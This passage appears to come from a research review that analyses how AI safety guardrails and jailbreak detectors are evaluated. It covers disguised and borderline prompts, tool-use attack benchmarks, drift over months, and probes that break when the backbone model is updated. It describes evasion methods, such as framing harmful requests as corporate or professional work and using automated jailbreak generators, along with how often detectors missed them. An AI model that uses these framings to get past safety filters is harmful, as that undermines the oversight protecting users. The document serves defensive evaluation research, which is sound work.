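The drop in the leading models' scores has at least three possible explanations. The models may have trained on the public prompts, the new prompts may be harder because they hide their intent, or they may have a style or purpose that the models weren't built for. Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination. All three explanations predict a lower score on the new set, so comparing the two totals can't distinguish between them.

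Young gives error rates for five of the new categories, which contain 105 disguised or borderline prompts. The percentages are consistent with nine models having been tested, and those models caught only about 15% of these prompts. They did worst on the 28 prompts with a corporate framing, blocking them in 8 of 252 attempts. Llama Guard 3 1B accounted for seven of those eight blocks.

The other 40 new prompts are 10 harmless ones and 30 from plainer categories: direct attempts to override instructions, openly dangerous requests and messages about mental-health crises. The paper doesn't give error rates for these prompts, but subtracting the results for the five reported categories from the totals implies that the models blocked at least 65% of the 30 plainer ones. If the category figures cover the nine models in the table, the share is about 90% or more. This estimate is rough because the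 paper's category figures and totals don't fully agree.

Young wrote both groups for the study, so memorization can't explain why the models did so much worse on the disguised prompts. Published prompts weren't always easy to catch either. The models made errors on 57% of a public collection of jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, but on 9–28% of JailbreakBench's direct requests, depending on the category. Memorization may still have raised the leading models' scores on public prompts, but how a request was presented seems to have mattered more than whether it was new.

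The labels may also contribute to the low scores on disguised prompts. The borderline prompts include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, a question about how lockpicking works for a locksmith's apprenticeship, and a customer's request for a late refund after a death in the family. There is little reason for a detector of harmful content to block any of these, but the test appears to count allowing them as a miss. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.89), which shows that they shared a standard, but the detectors' makers may have used a different one.

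A test with four groups of requests could separate the effect of new material from the effect of disguise. A researcher would collect published requests, write new ones of the same kind, and present each request both plainly and disguised as professional work. Worse classifier performance on new requests in both styles would suggest memorization, while worse performance on disguised requests, whether published or new, would suggest that the disguise was responsible. The test would also need genuine professional questions as matched controls.

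### VISTA-Guard on tools from other benchmarks

Yan and colleagues trained VISTA-Guard themselves, so they could choose outside material that wasn't in its training data. They tested it on 9,216 episodes from ToolEmu and SafeToolBench, including both attacks and harmless calls. They hadn't used either benchmark to build TRUST-BENCH, and the types of tool were also new to the detector.

The results again use GuardedJoint, which is 100 minus twice the miss rate and 1.5 times the false-alarm rate, with a floor of zero. The table gives each score with both error rates:

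| Detector | TRUST-BENCH: score (missed / false alarms) | Outside episodes: score (missed / false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard, Mistral 7B | 84.2 (4.2% / 5.0%) | 56.9 (2.4% / 25.5%) |
| VISTA-Guard, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.9 (9.6% / 10.6%) | 44.8 (9.5% / 24.1%) |
| VISTA-Guard, Qwen3 8B | 67.6 (7.6% / 11.6%) | 37.7 (7.9% / 31.0%) |
| Word-frequency classifier | 55.2 (9.1% / 17.7%) | 50.3 (1.6% / 31.0%) |
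| ToolShield | 0 (100% / 0%) | 43.3 (8.3% / 26.7%) |
| BERT | 21.9 (8.0% / 48.1%) | 0 (73.3% / 2.7%) |

The best version missed a smaller share of attacks than before, and its score fell only because its false-alarm rate rose fivefold. If one call in 1,000 were an attack, it would block about 260 harmless calls for each attack it caught.

Generally higher scores for unfamiliar calls would explain both the fewer misses and the additional false alarms. In that case, a higher threshold might recover much of the loss, but the paper gives no AUROC for this set, so it isn't clear how well the detector still ranked attacks above harmless calls. Malware detection has a similar problem. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a filter flagged 0.09% of harmless files built with familiar software tools and 29.9% of those built with an unfamiliar set.

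Yan and colleagues' conclusion that VISTA-Guard remains the strongest family of trained detectors on new tools holds only for the Mistral version. The other five all scored below the word-frequency classifier, although all but one had beaten it on TRUST-BENCH. Each score outside TRUST-BENCH is a single result, and the Mistral version's scores on TRUST-BENCH had varied widely between folds.

### Whether the outside attacks were more overt

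ToolShield's results suggest that the outside attacks were easier to recognize. Yan and colleagues say it failed on TRUST-BENCH because its rules flag openly dangerous calls, while the benchmark's attacks look ordinary. On the outside set, the same rules caught about 92% of attacks. The word-frequency classifier also missed far fewer attacks there than on TRUST-BENCH, but BERT, a small language model, missed far more, so the outside attacks weren't easier for every detector. Yan and colleagues describe the outside set as simpler than attacks with fully hidden triggers.

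A second test used only attacks, all 1,040 of which came from the same two benchmarks. The team had set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 TRUST-BENCH episodes, 108 of them harmless, and kept those thresholds fixed for the test. A version of VISTA-Guard that focused on the settings of the final call caught 99.52% of the attacks, missing five. It caught every attack from SafeToolBench and 95.54% of those from ToolEmu, which implies that only 112 attacks came from ToolEmu. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects SafeToolBench.

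This result is surprising because a version given only those settings had blocked 89.0% of harmless calls on TRUST-BENCH. Perhaps the settings in the outside attacks were more openly dangerous. But a keyword rule caught only 0.67% of the attacks at the same false-alarm limit, so they didn't simply contain the words on its list.

The detector may also give a high score to any unfamiliar call. A set containing only attacks can't rule this out, since a detector that blocked every unfamiliar call would catch 100% of them. The frozen threshold limits false alarms on TRUST-BENCH, not on ToolEmu or SafeToolBench. The reported AUROC of 1.00 doesn't rule it out either. With no harmless outside calls available, the AUROC presumably compares outside attacks with harmless TRUST-BENCH calls, which a detector could separate by recognizing the benchmark.

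VISTA-Guard's lead over a simpler detector also depends heavily on the threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate, logistic regression caught 18.46% of the attacks, 81 points fewer than VISTA-Guard. But its AUROC was 0.92, which is possible only if most of the attacks it missed scored just below the threshold. If the AUROC uses the same 108 harmless episodes, logistic regression must have caught more than 80% of attacks at a 15% false-alarm rate.

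The paper does not report how many TRUST-BENCH attacks this version catches at the same frozen threshold, or how many harmless ToolEmu and SafeToolBench calls it blocks. Both measurements would help explain the result.

### Miss rates over months

A deployed filter receives new material continuously, so its miss rate over months would be the most direct evidence of how it handles new attacks. Such evidence is scarce. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) consider testing on providers' traffic to be the most accurate method, but not feasible because of data privacy. Finding misses also takes a lot of work. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and a filter misses 5% of attacks, 100,000 prompts would contain about five misses, and reviewers would have to check nearly everything the filter allowed to find them.

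Piet and colleagues built a substitute from dated records, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts are real messages to a chatbot. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated traffic. To simulate it, the team chose ten jailbreaks a day from a public website, favouring those with many or quickly rising votes, and added a different harmful request to each.

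A detector trained on the first month's data and left unchanged got worse slowly over the next nine months. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its miss rate in the final month was 2.5%.

That figure may understate the difficulty of new jailbreaks. The 3,000 simulated attacks come from 76 distinct jailbreak texts, so each text appears about 39 times on average, with a different request each time. Splitting by date doesn't keep versions of one source together, so a text that was popular in the first month could return in later months, when the detector had already trained on it. Reporting the miss rate separately for texts that first appeared after training would show how much the repeats helped.

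Repeated texts may also explain part of the success of retraining. When the detector retrained every week on its own verdicts, it missed only 0.3% of attacks at a 0.1% false alarm rate, the same as with human labels. Without retraining, its performance fell by a few percentage points over months of gradual change. The retrained detector did much worse on jailbreaks generated by two automated methods that were absent from the dataset, catching 10% from one and 14% from the other among prompts that produced a harmful response.

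The malware study shows how researchers could report a similar test for guardrails. In that study, researchers trained a detector on three months of files, fixed its threshold and tested each later month separately. AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but the threshold meant to give 0.1% false alarms produced 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Files from malware families absent from training grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70–96% of those files, compared with 97–99% of files from known families. An overall AUROC would not have shown the extra false alarms or the lower detection rate for new families.

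A guardrail's performance can also change when the attacks stay the same. Some detectors read the internal activations of the language model they protect, so an update to that model alters their input. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) sets out a test that keeps the detector and its threshold fixed while the model changes. The test counts a detector as damaged if its false-alarm rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. A detector that blocks fewer harmless prompts after an update may also be missing more attacks, even though the change could look like an improvement to users.
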